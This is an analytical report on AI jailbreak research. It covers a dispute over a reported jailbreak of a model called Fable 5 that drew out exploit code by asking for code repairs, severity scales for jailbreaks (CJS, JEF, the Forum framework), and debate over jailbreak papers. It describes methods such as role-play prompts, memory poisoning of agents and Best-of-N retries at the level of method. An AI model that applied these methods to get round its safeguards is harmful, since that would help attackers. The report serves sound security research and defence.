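The researchers got their results by asking the model to repair code. The fullest outside account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris. Anthropic had shown her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in, and that after several manual steps they had scripts that tested whether the repairs worked. She considered this ordinary defensive work and did not count it as a bypass.

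Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result a little differently, reporting that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case produced code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The two accounts are probably compatible, because a common way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails. A script written for that test would also work as an attack on a system without the repair.

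Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker could already get everything the report described elsewhere.

This is good evidence about the particular flaws in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a test on easy flaws can't show whether the same request would also have got Fable 5 to find hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it ran the tests itself. Its first statement, on 12 June, was also incomplete. It described a demonstration involving "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" without mentioning planted flaws or exploit code.

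### The case for the order and against it

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but had received only verbal evidence from them.

There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. Nobody could have established in three days how far a new bypass extended, and Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent about two weeks reviewing the report. If the bypass had been broad, leaving access open for those two weeks could have caused serious harm.

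However, the order was a poor fit for that worry. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, who would have kept access under the order if Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship. The lack of detail also meant that Anthropic could not immediately test what officials feared. Anthropic's main objection was that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry, so a rule that one of them justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. The premise is hard to dispute, since UK AISI reported in 2025 that it had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. According to Anthropic, though, none of Fable 5's testers, including UK AISI, had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

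Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. By her account, her colleagues had not read the report. The letter is therefore evidence of how much defenders wanted the models back, but offers little evidence of what the researchers had found. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

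Almost everyone who judged the report had a stake in the matter. Anthropic had a product off the market. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Moussouris runs a company that helps others handle reports of flaws. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she also sits on an advisory committee of the department whose order she was criticising. People without a stake could not check any of the accounts because the report was not public.

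### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

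Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only hurt defenders. She seems to have been half right. The classifier stops the technique as the researchers used it (the 99% figure doesn't cover other ways of asking), but it also hurts defenders roughly as much as she expected. The benefit is also doubtful, because when the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, an attacker loses very little.

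Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and the purpose is to keep dangerous requests blocked even when a classifier makes a small error. Fable 5's margin was wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests within the margin, even though it has beaten a safeguard, and it put the Amazon technique in that class.

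### Four scores and a level

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June and named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in drafting it. In early July Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

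An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public exploit tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different offensive tasks |
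| Ease of weaponization | How little work lies between knowing the technique and having a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking knowledge the output replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the user needs. A prompt that anyone can paste would score high on both if it produces code that only an expert could have written. If getting the same code takes a long series of carefully adjusted prompts, only the capability gain is high. The capability gain is lower if the model gives many answers and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still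 needs hacking knowledge.

The assessor adds the four scores and looks up the level for the total. With $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ for the scores in the order of the table, and $T$ for the lookup, the provisional level is

$$L_0 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ T(G+B+W+D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

and the final level $L$ can be higher than $L_0$ but never lower.

Adding the scores may seem crude, but it has a possible justification. Suppose the expected harm is roughly a product of four quantities: how much an attacker gains from each use ($g$), how many tasks the technique works on ($b$), how often a person who has it can turn it into an attack ($w$), and how many people get hold of it ($d$). Then

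$$\log(g \cdot b \cdot w \cdot d) = \log g + \log b + \log w + \log d.$$

If each score rises with the logarithm of the quantity it measures, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, which suits a scale whose levels go up by multiples. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", so it may have intended something like this, but nobody has shown that the individual scores are logarithmic.

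The sum fails when the capability gain is zero, because the product is then zero however easy and well known the jailbreak is, but the sum would still include points from the other three axes. A famous prompt that makes a model recite a beginner's tutorial could be rated a medium threat. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when the capability gain is zero and assigns CJS-0, which makes marginal risk part of the first step.

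The rule against lowering a level presumably has to do with who does the scoring. A developer will usually be tempted to call a jailbreak of its own product minor, so discretion in that direction is the more dangerous kind. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a level, and says there may be others:

- The model has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
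- Nobody can fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other known ones.

The rule protects only the total, so a developer that wants a low level can still get one by giving low scores on the axes. A zero on the first axis is enough to produce a low level, whatever the other scores are.

### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic's examples imagine a jailbreak that gets a model to find it on different dates.

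Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021. The capability gain from a jailbreak that finds it is therefore large, so the assessor goes on to the other axes. Breadth scores 0 if the technique works only on this flaw, and discoverability scores 0 if the person who discovered the technique has told only the developer. The total could then be modest even though the jailbreak had exposed one of the worst flaws in years. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this case, since it applies even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

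Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that makes a current model find it has a capability gain of zero. Scoring stops there, and the level is CJS-0 even if the prompt is public and works the first time. As with the fraudster's Danish letters, only the attacker's alternatives have changed.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two more examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

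The technique would also have scored CJS-0, or very close to it, if Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right. But Anthropic wrote the scale afterwards, so the score is not independent support for its side of the dispute. An official who thought the technique might reach harder flaws would have given it a higher capability gain and perhaps a much higher level. With the scale, though, both sides would at least have known to test whether asking Fable 5 for repairs could produce anything that freely available models couldn't. The result of that test would have been a better basis for an order than the verbal evidence Anthropic says it received.

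### The scale and the five meanings of "theoretical"

The axes cover some of the reasons for calling an attack theoretical much better than others.

| Reason for calling an attack theoretical | Where it appears in CJS |
|---|---|
| Real attackers lack the access or money | Partly in ease of weaponization and discoverability |
| Nobody uses the target | Nowhere |
| Success gives the attacker nothing useful | Capability gain |
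| An easier route leads to the same harm | Capability gain |
| There is no known case | Nowhere, though an assessor could use a case as a reason to raise the level |

It makes sense for Anthropic to leave out the second reason, because it wrote the scale for products that people already use. A researcher applying the scale to an obsolete model would need to add that question.

A jailbreak can score zero on capability gain for two reasons, and the developer should record which one applies because they can call for different responses. The model's exploit code may not run, or it may run but do nothing beyond what anyone can already download. In the first case, a better model could make the jailbreak dangerous within months, so the developer should test it again at the next release. In the second, a better model is a concern only if it starts to produce something the free tools don't.

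The severity scale has no separate axis for known misuse, but Anthropic does consider it when responding to a jailbreak. Anthropic promises to start on countermeasures at once for the most severe class, and its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Below that level, scores are based on how easily misuse could happen, regardless of whether it has.

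### Objections

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, makes the most detailed criticism of Anthropic's criteria. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and Anthropic cites it as a model for its criteria. The article calls the criteria a solid foundation but argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility. It favors handing the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The article's author has an interest too, as a founding member of AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI flaws, which covers much more than jailbreaks and had reached version 0.8.

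The worry about ownership is well founded, because scoring capability gain depends so much on judgment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers already dispute the severity of outside testers' findings. A published scale might help testers somewhat, since a developer would have to name the existing tool that makes a finding worthless, and the tester could then try that tool.

Resilient Cyber's other criticism comes from experience with CVSS. A severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system matters. The newsletter reports that defenders who used EPSS to choose repairs by predicted exploitation got the same protection for an eighth of the effort, and that the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. CJS improves on CVSS in one respect, because it accounts for what attackers can already do. But it gives a jailbreak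 the same level whether the model answers customers' questions or controls a company's servers. An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build at present, because EPSS is trained on a large record of exploited flaws and no such record exists for jailbreaks.

A moving baseline also lets a developer excuse a jailbreak by pointing to a rival's product, and some rivals have weak safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its tests of four leading models, reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. If a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool, a cheap break of Gemini lowers the score of an expensive break of Fable 5. But this applies only to tasks the rival can do, so a jailbreak that released abilities only Mythos has would keep its full capability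 gain.

The scale also covers only hacking. Anthropic's cyber classifiers leave out fraud, scams and social engineering that doesn't involve malicious software, so a jailbreak that gets a model to write letters from a fake bank has no CJS level. A jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon has no level either. The axes could probably be adapted to biology, but capability gain would be much harder to score. A tester can run exploit code to see whether it works, but finding out whether instructions help a novice takes a laboratory trial, and the trial by Hong and colleagues left the answer uncertain.

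### 0DIN's formula

A vendor's scheme shows how much depends on the choice of axes. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, ranks them with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F)$$

$V$ is the share of the tested developers whose models the technique breaks, and $M$ is the share of tested models. $R$ is the share of forbidden subjects for which it works. $F$ is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 developers, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality:

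$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.667 + 0.3 \times 0.8) = 6.95$$

The formula doesn't account for what attackers can do without the jailbreak, so a technique could score 10 by producing excellent answers that anyone can find in a library. The closest requirement is that a technique must work on at least one model outside three families that 0DIN considers too prone to breaking their own rules.

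The formula also gives a surprisingly low score to a universal jailbreak of one very capable model. 0DIN caps its counts at 5 developers and 31 models. Suppose a technique breaks only Fable 5, but does so on every subject with perfect answers:

$$10 \times \left(0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 0.15 \times \tfrac{1}{31} + 0.3 + 0.3\right) \approx 6.55$$

This is less than the 6.95 in 0DIN's example, although the Fable 5 jailbreak might be the only one of the two that gives a skilled attacker anything new. On the CJS scale it could well be critical. The ratings differ partly because the scales have different purposes. 0DIN is deciding which techniques are worth paying for, and one that works on many developers' models reveals a common weakness, whereas Anthropic is deciding how fast to respond to a jailbreak of its own product. JEF scores are a poor way to estimate danger.

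### After the first draft

Anthropic immediately used the scale in a programme it opened on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable 5. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) describes the four axes as Anthropic's way of measuring what researchers submit.

In October Anthropic also dealt with part of the defenders' complaint by changing who gets blocked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Anthropic tested the arrangement on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten simulated hacking operations, five attempts at each. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier they blocked 46 at some point, and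 the other 4 succeeded. In the middle tier, which allows simulated attacks on systems the tester has permission to attack, they blocked none and the model completed 34. Verification lets Anthropic keep strict safeguards for unverified users and still help professionals, but it gives attackers a reason to steal or fake a verified account, a kind of bypass that CJS doesn't rate.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, followed in November with version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* reports that it also deals with cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* lists its four scores, each from 0 to 3: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These match Anthropic's axes almost one for one.

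The Forum gives capability gain more influence over the result than the other scores. With a plain sum, a jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on everything else would total 10, while one that scores 3 for capability gain and 0 on everything else would total 3. A widely known jailbreak of little use would then far outrank a secret one that gave its user an unrestricted model. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should prevent the worst of these reversals. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and says the developer should handle it through its usual policies and security practices.

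In the new version, the scale belongs to several companies instead of one, but it is still used to grade their own products. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

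## The case against most new jailbreak papers, and the replies

In April 2025 Javier Rando, who studies the security of language models, published an essay called *Do not write that jailbreak paper* in the blog track of the ICLR conference. He advised other researchers not to write most of the jailbreak papers they were planning, because he thought researchers learn almost nothing from most new jailbreaks. He did not argue that jailbreaks are harmless.

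### The argument

It has four steps:

1. Refusal is a security feature, and a jailbreak is a tool for evaluating it.
2. The first jailbreaks revealed a new weakness, which was that a model may answer a forbidden request if the user changes the wording.
3. Most later papers only raise the success rate of attacks on weaknesses that people already know about.
4. Researchers learn little from such papers, so most of them are not worth writing.

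Rando also credits GCG and methods in which one language model writes the prompts that break another, because they showed new ways to attack models on a large scale. He thinks the field then became like the ImageNet contest, in which research groups competed over accuracy on one collection of photographs. The papers he criticizes take a model known to be vulnerable to some method, change the method slightly and report a success rate 5% higher. His most common example is role-play, where authors keep inventing fictional scenes for the same forbidden requests.

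He supports the third step with examples but gives no count. Iyer and colleagues' 1,350 differently named jailbreaks are consistent with it, but a count of names doesn't show how many share a weakness. Later work on measurement by Chouldechova and colleagues also supports his case. They found that repeating a request can work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak, so a gain of 5% may not even be a real improvement.

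Rando's last step is that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG and ignore its slightly improved successors. This suggests that the improvements were not very useful, but the argument fits badly with his first step. If a jailbreak is a measuring tool, a developer who tests a new model with an attack from 2023 will probably overestimate the model's robustness, so a stronger version would be useful. Researchers may keep using the original GCG just out of habit.

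### What Rando would accept

Rando gives three criteria for a jailbreak paper at a main conference:

- It breaks a model or defence whose makers claim that it is robust, using requests that their own policy forbids.
- It reveals a new vulnerability and does not iterate on an old one.
- It explores a new threat model, for example in agents or in models that take images as well as text.

His example of a suitable target is Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defence that disrupts a model's internal states when the model begins to produce something harmful. Anyone who had believed the original claims about it learned something from the tests in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. The defended model refused 38.5% of the harmless prompts in one collection, up from 4% without the defence. The makers had tested it only with attacks that try to force a particular kind of opening line. It was moderately vulnerable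 to attacks that used other openings, and highly vulnerable to a white-box attack guided by the model's internal states.

The ban on old vulnerabilities rules out new role-play scenes and new encodings. It also rules out papers showing that a small change revives an attack after a patch, since researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. How much it rules out depends on what counts as a separate weakness. The ban would exclude nearly every jailbreak since the first if "changing the input can defeat refusal" is a single weakness, but very few if every cipher counts separately. Rando's examples put the line between these extremes, at families of technique. The criterion about new threat models is probably best read as an alternative way to qualify, since an attack on Circuit Breakers doesn't need a new kind of product.

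### The comparison with buffer overflows

Rando wants the field to behave as security researchers did after they learned about buffer overflows. A buffer is a fixed stretch of memory that a program sets aside for an input, such as a name. If the program doesn't check the input's length, an input that is too long overwrites the neighbouring memory. An attacker can use this to change the address that tells the processor where to continue, and so make it run the attacker's instructions. *Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit* made the technique famous in 1996. According to Rando, researchers did not then write hundreds of academic papers on yet another buffer overflow.

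The contributions he considers important either changed the attack or blocked it. Return-into-libc attacks sent the processor to code already in memory, so they worked even on systems that prevented instructions in the buffer from running. One defence, the stack canary, is a value next to the return address that the program checks before using the address. Address space layout randomisation moves code to unpredictable places, and control-flow integrity restricts where a program may jump.

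People kept finding many ordinary buffer overflows, but they reported them to software makers and the CVE catalogue. The comparison is therefore mainly an argument about where to report variants. A new wording that gets an assistant to write scam letters can go straight to the developer without becoming a paper. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) describes working this way. He found about a hundred flaws in web applications and reported them to the developers, but seldom made them public because there was nothing to learn from the particular exploit. When he and his PhD adviser found flaws in over half of the Chrome browser extensions they studied, they published the results so that other programmers could avoid the same class of mistake.

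The comparison is also weaker because researchers seldom understand a jailbreak as well as programmers understand a buffer overflow. A programmer can see why an overflow works and can usually tell whether the next one has the same cause. Two role-play prompts may succeed for different reasons, so a variant that looks trivial might reveal something new, and the researcher may not know whether it does until the work is done.

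### Lessons and dangers

None of Rando's criteria requires a victim, a motive or any gain to the attacker. Suppose a fraudster gets a model to write fake bank letters by presenting the request as a fictional scene. The developer blocks that scene, but a slightly different one still works. Under Rando's criteria nobody should write a paper about this, but the developer needs to know immediately. A white-box attack on Circuit Breakers could meet the criteria without endangering anyone.

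Some critics object on practical grounds. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, writes that companies don't care about jailbreaks and that he can't entirely disagree. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI used a huge amount of computing time to look for them, though it may be truer of companies that only build on other people's models. Rando's complaint doesn't depend on whether companies care.

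Four published papers show how the two tests can combine. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents UK AISI's automated attack. MINJA, one of the attacks catalogued by Mia and colleagues, uses ordinary queries to plant content in an agent's memory, which can affect a later task. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tried familiar tricks on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) mathematically models Best-of-N jailbreaking, an existing attack that keeps submitting altered versions of a request until one works.

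| | Shown to matter in practice | Not shown to matter in practice |
|---|---|---|
| New weakness | *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*: a new class of attack that worked on deployed safeguards, as two companies confirmed by repeating it | MINJA: a route through stored memory that a chatbot without memory doesn't have, but it works only if the agent later retrieves the planted entry |
| Known weakness | Dhahbi and Thimmaraju: documented tricks that worked on leading commercial models, including the pretence of security testing that real attackers have used | *Escaping Alignment*: an existing attack, tested only on open models of intermediate size and only in English |

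Some of these placements are debatable. One could call Boundary Point Jailbreaking a new way to exploit a known weakness, since people already knew that attackers could fool a filter. It also has no known victims. The case for its importance rests on the two companies' replications and on Zhu and colleagues' finding that it barely reduced a strong model's accuracy. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju accessed their models through the standard API, which may lack some of the consumer product's safeguards.

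*Escaping Alignment* shows that researchers can learn something new from a known weakness. Earlier studies found that Best-of-N's success rises with the number of tries by a fixed power law, which would let a developer test a few hundred tries and predict the result of many thousands. *Escaping Alignment* reports that the law is not fixed, so such predictions may be wrong. Rando's ban on old vulnerabilities, read strictly, would exclude this paper, but he would probably make an exception because he objects mainly to papers whose only result is a higher score.

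### Replies from Rando's colleagues

The ICLR Blogposts copy of the essay includes replies that Rando had collected. Some colleagues told him that incremental work is valuable because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather those people work on problems where they are more likely to make a difference. Carlini goes further and says trying to break systems is the best way to learn how they work, since the attacker has to understand a system better than its builder did. This is a good reason for students to attack models, but not to publish every result. A student could learn as much by rebuilding a published attack and checking its success rate, which would also be more useful to other researchers.

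Others said that authors are bad judges of their own impact and that reviewers should decide instead. Rando calls this "a great point" and suggests consulting colleagues and outside reviewers while a project is still an idea. The objection limits what an essay addressed to authors can achieve, because most will decide that their own paper is the exception. It doesn't show that the criteria are wrong, and reviewers could use them too.

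Another reply is that systems are becoming more robust. Rando accepts this, but attributes most of the progress to closed products with many components and says that worst-case robustness remains unsolved. UK AISI's tests support both sides, since its experts jailbroke both an older and a newer system but needed far longer for the newer one.

In a 2026 ICML position paper, Rando and colleagues respond to a related suggestion that layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough. They agree that such layers protect users, but worry that complicated and secret systems prevent rigorous testing. They cite earlier cases in which keeping researchers out led to serious security breaches.

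More robust products weaken the case for small improvements to attacks on old models. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) reports tests of jailbreaks against input and output filters as well as the model itself. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. However, different filters may have caught different techniques, and a developer who installed every filter would also get every filter's false alarms. An attack that still beats a leading product also deserves more attention than it would have in 2023.

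### Fresh attacks for developers

Developers have a practical reason to want new jailbreaks. They train their models on known attacks, so a test made of old attacks gradually stops measuring anything. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to turn jailbreak attacks into safety benchmarks that are easy to update. Carlini would probably call this useful but insufficient, because he thinks there can be no single benchmark for security and the only attack that matters is one designed for the particular defence. By that standard, developers need attacks tailored to their defences more than they need another general attack.

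In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attacks that break a model most often are also the most useful for defending it. For each of ten kinds of attack, they put examples of that attack into Llama-3-8B's prompt as a defence and measured how safe the defended model was. They then compared the attacks' ranking by usefulness with their ranking by success rate.

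The rankings barely agreed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Optimised suffixes, the family that includes GCG, had the highest success rate but ranked seventh in usefulness, while role-play ranked second despite never succeeding against the undefended model. With only ten attacks, the true relation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive, and the experiment used only one small model and one defence. Still, it shows that a high success rate doesn't reliably indicate that a defender will find an attack useful.

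An attack's usefulness also depends on which other attacks the developer already has. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. If $v(S)$ is how well the defence works when the developer builds it from a set of attacks $S$, the credit for attack $a$ is

$$\phi_a = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_a^{\pi}\cup\{a\}) - v(P_a^{\pi})\right].$$

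Here $n$ is the number of attacks, $\pi$ is an order in which the developer might add them, and $P_a^{\pi}$ is the set of attacks that come before $a$ in that order. The formula averages what $a$ adds over all possible orders.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a role-play attack improves the defence by 0.40, a slight variant alone also improves it by 0.40, and the two together improve it by 0.42. Whichever the developer adds first contributes 0.40 and the other contributes 0.02, so averaging over the two orders gives each a credit of 0.21. That is a fair way to share the credit afterwards, but a researcher deciding whether to create the variant when the original already exists should expect it to add only 0.02. If he then tests the variant alone, he can report 0.40. This is roughly Rando's complaint, applied to defence instead of attack.

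### Jailbreaks as evidence about control

Rando himself makes one of the best arguments for studying harmless jailbreaks. He writes that jailbreaks also help evaluate the broader problem of how well developers can make models behave as they want. A developer that can't reliably stop a chatbot from writing insults, even harmless ones, has some reason to doubt whether it could prevent worse behaviour.

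This is a good answer to somebody who dismisses a jailbreak because its output is harmless, but it does little to justify the hundredth variant. Someone already 99% sure that users can jailbreak a given model can become at most one percentage point surer from another jailbreak. An experiment is more informative when its result is uncertain, such as a test of a new training method whose makers say it solves the problem. Jailbreaks are also rather weak evidence about how a model behaves when nobody is trying to mislead it. Rando would prefer that researchers work on the broader problem directly and recommends an agenda by Anwar and colleagues that lists hundreds of open challenges.

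### Proposals to study defences

Several papers from 2026 recommend spending more effort on defences. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju want researchers to ask which safeguard failed instead of which attack worked. They divide safeguards by whether each one examines the request or the answer, and by whether it looks for forbidden words or harmful intent. They designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one of the four resulting checkpoints, and ran 3,312 tests.

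By the usual count, 22.6% of the attacks succeeded. The figure rose to 52.7% when Dhahbi and Thimmaraju gave credit for partial answers. Partial credit can hardly lower a score, so much of the difference comes from the scoring. With partial credit, attacks aimed at word filters on the request scored 13%, while those aimed at checks on the answer scored 72–79%.

Developers might well learn from those figures that they should improve their checks on answers. But Dhahbi and Thimmaraju could not see the safeguards and had to infer them from which techniques worked. An attack aimed at an answer filter might succeed because the filter is weak, because the product has no such filter, or because the model never recognised the request as harmful. Outsiders can't switch off the blocking in GPT-5.6 to measure its effect, as OpenAI could.

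*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) studies how defences work together, within one stage of processing and across several. It groups similar attacks, gives those in the same group the same query limit, and picks effective ones to represent each group. Defence research of this kind still needs attacks, but only a few strong ones from each group, which fits Rando's view that more variants are of little use.

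Zhang (2026) argues for changing what researchers get rewarded for in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 distinct attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The imbalance is larger among the jailbreak methods that Mia and colleagues kept after screening, with 116 attacks and 63 defences.

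Zhang's ratio depends heavily on the choice of surveys. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers. One survey of black-box attacks accounts for 172 of the attack papers and only 5 of the defence papers. Without it, the totals are nearly equal, at 615 and 558. If the most defence-heavy survey, which covers defences with mathematical guarantees, is also left out, the totals are 596 and 396. An imbalance is likely, but its size is uncertain.

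Zhang thinks attacks are easier to publish because an attacker needs to break only one version of one model, while a defence has to hold against many attacks without making the model less useful. *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, a personal opinion piece, gives much the same explanation. Companies may also keep their working defences secret, which would make defence look more neglected in published work than it is.

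Zhang discusses two objections. The first is that researchers must understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should produce more attacks. Zhang accepts this for some subjects, but not for those that researchers have spent years mapping. The second is that good defences exist and companies need help putting them into products. Zhang agrees that this is part of the problem, but answers that private engineering doesn't give researchers shared knowledge of what works.

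### What to fund first

With money for only one project, Rando would probably either attack a defence for which strong claims have been made or move from jailbreaks to the wider problem of control. Carlini would probably also choose the attack, since he is known for breaking published defences. In *Why I attack* he argues that nobody can fix a system without knowing that it is broken. He is perhaps the most prominent defender of attack papers, but he mostly defends different papers from the ones Rando wants to stop.

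*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) blames a decade of slow progress on researchers chasing target scores without rigorous evaluation. Schwinn and colleagues would presumably start with a narrow problem that researchers can measure properly, as Rando and colleagues would for scientific work. Zhang would pay for defences that outsiders can examine and for the engineering needed to use them.

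Someone concerned only with present danger might choose none of these. A new laboratory trial with 2026 models, or a test of familiar tricks on current products, would better show who is at risk, even if the tricks were too old to interest Rando. These priorities compete for the same researchers, but hardly any of them would lead to testing another role-play jailbreak on an old open model.

### Jailbreak research since the essay

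Researchers do not appear to have taken Rando's advice to write less. Iyer and colleagues' counts of papers, which are incomplete and include other attacks as well as jailbreaks, rose again in early 2026.

The type of work has probably changed more. Mia and colleagues describe a shift from chatbots to agents, with attacks on planning, memory, tools and messages between agents. In their own experiments, a defence could block the harmful final answer while the agent's planning or use of tools remained unsafe. A paper that scored only the answer would have missed this. Rando had suggested studying agents, but companies were already turning their models into agents, so researchers might have studied them without his suggestion.

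Some researchers now feel they have to answer Rando. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) cites his view that merely discovering a jailbreak does little for safety research. It offers a method for choosing among jailbreaks and a benchmark of requests for technical information that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The title suggests an attacker with no special skill, a more practical concern than any of Rando's criteria. Papers on old attacks, such as *Escaping Alignment*, also continue to appear. To find out whether variants now make up a smaller share of jailbreak papers, somebody would have to classify a sample from before and after April 2025 by the weakness each paper exploits.

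## How conference reviewers and AI developers judge submitted attacks

Rando's advice was for authors, but reviewers decide which jailbreak papers appear at the main conferences, and AI developers decide which reported jailbreaks to fix. The two groups look for different things in an attack, and their conditions can conflict. For example, a conference may ask a researcher for code that a developer has forbidden them to share.

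ICLR's decisions are the easiest to study because it publishes reviews, scores and authors' replies on the website OpenReview, even for papers it rejects. The scores only roughly predict the decisions. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Statistics*, an unofficial count, gives an average score of 6.43 out of 10 for accepted papers and 4.77 for rejected ones, but ICLR rejected at least one paper that averaged 7.5 and accepted one that averaged 3.7. ICLR says the senior reviewers who recommend decisions also consider the authors' replies, the discussion and their own assessment of the paper.

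A security incident disrupted reviewing the next year. Somebody widely shared the names of authors and reviewers, which were supposed to be secret, and some people harassed reviewers or tried to collude with them. The 2026 scores are therefore less reliable evidence of whether authors' answers changed reviewers' minds.

### What the calls for papers ask

Security conferences tend to set more conditions for attack papers. In its 2025 call, USENIX Security required authors to discuss the ethics of their work and share their data and code by default, or explain why they couldn't. The IEEE symposium has told authors that they should normally warn the makers of a vulnerable product and that 45 to 90 days' notice before publication is enough. ACM CCS and NDSS, the other two leading security conferences, also expect authors to deal with ethical problems. Several security conferences have a separate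 committee that tries to run the code of accepted papers.

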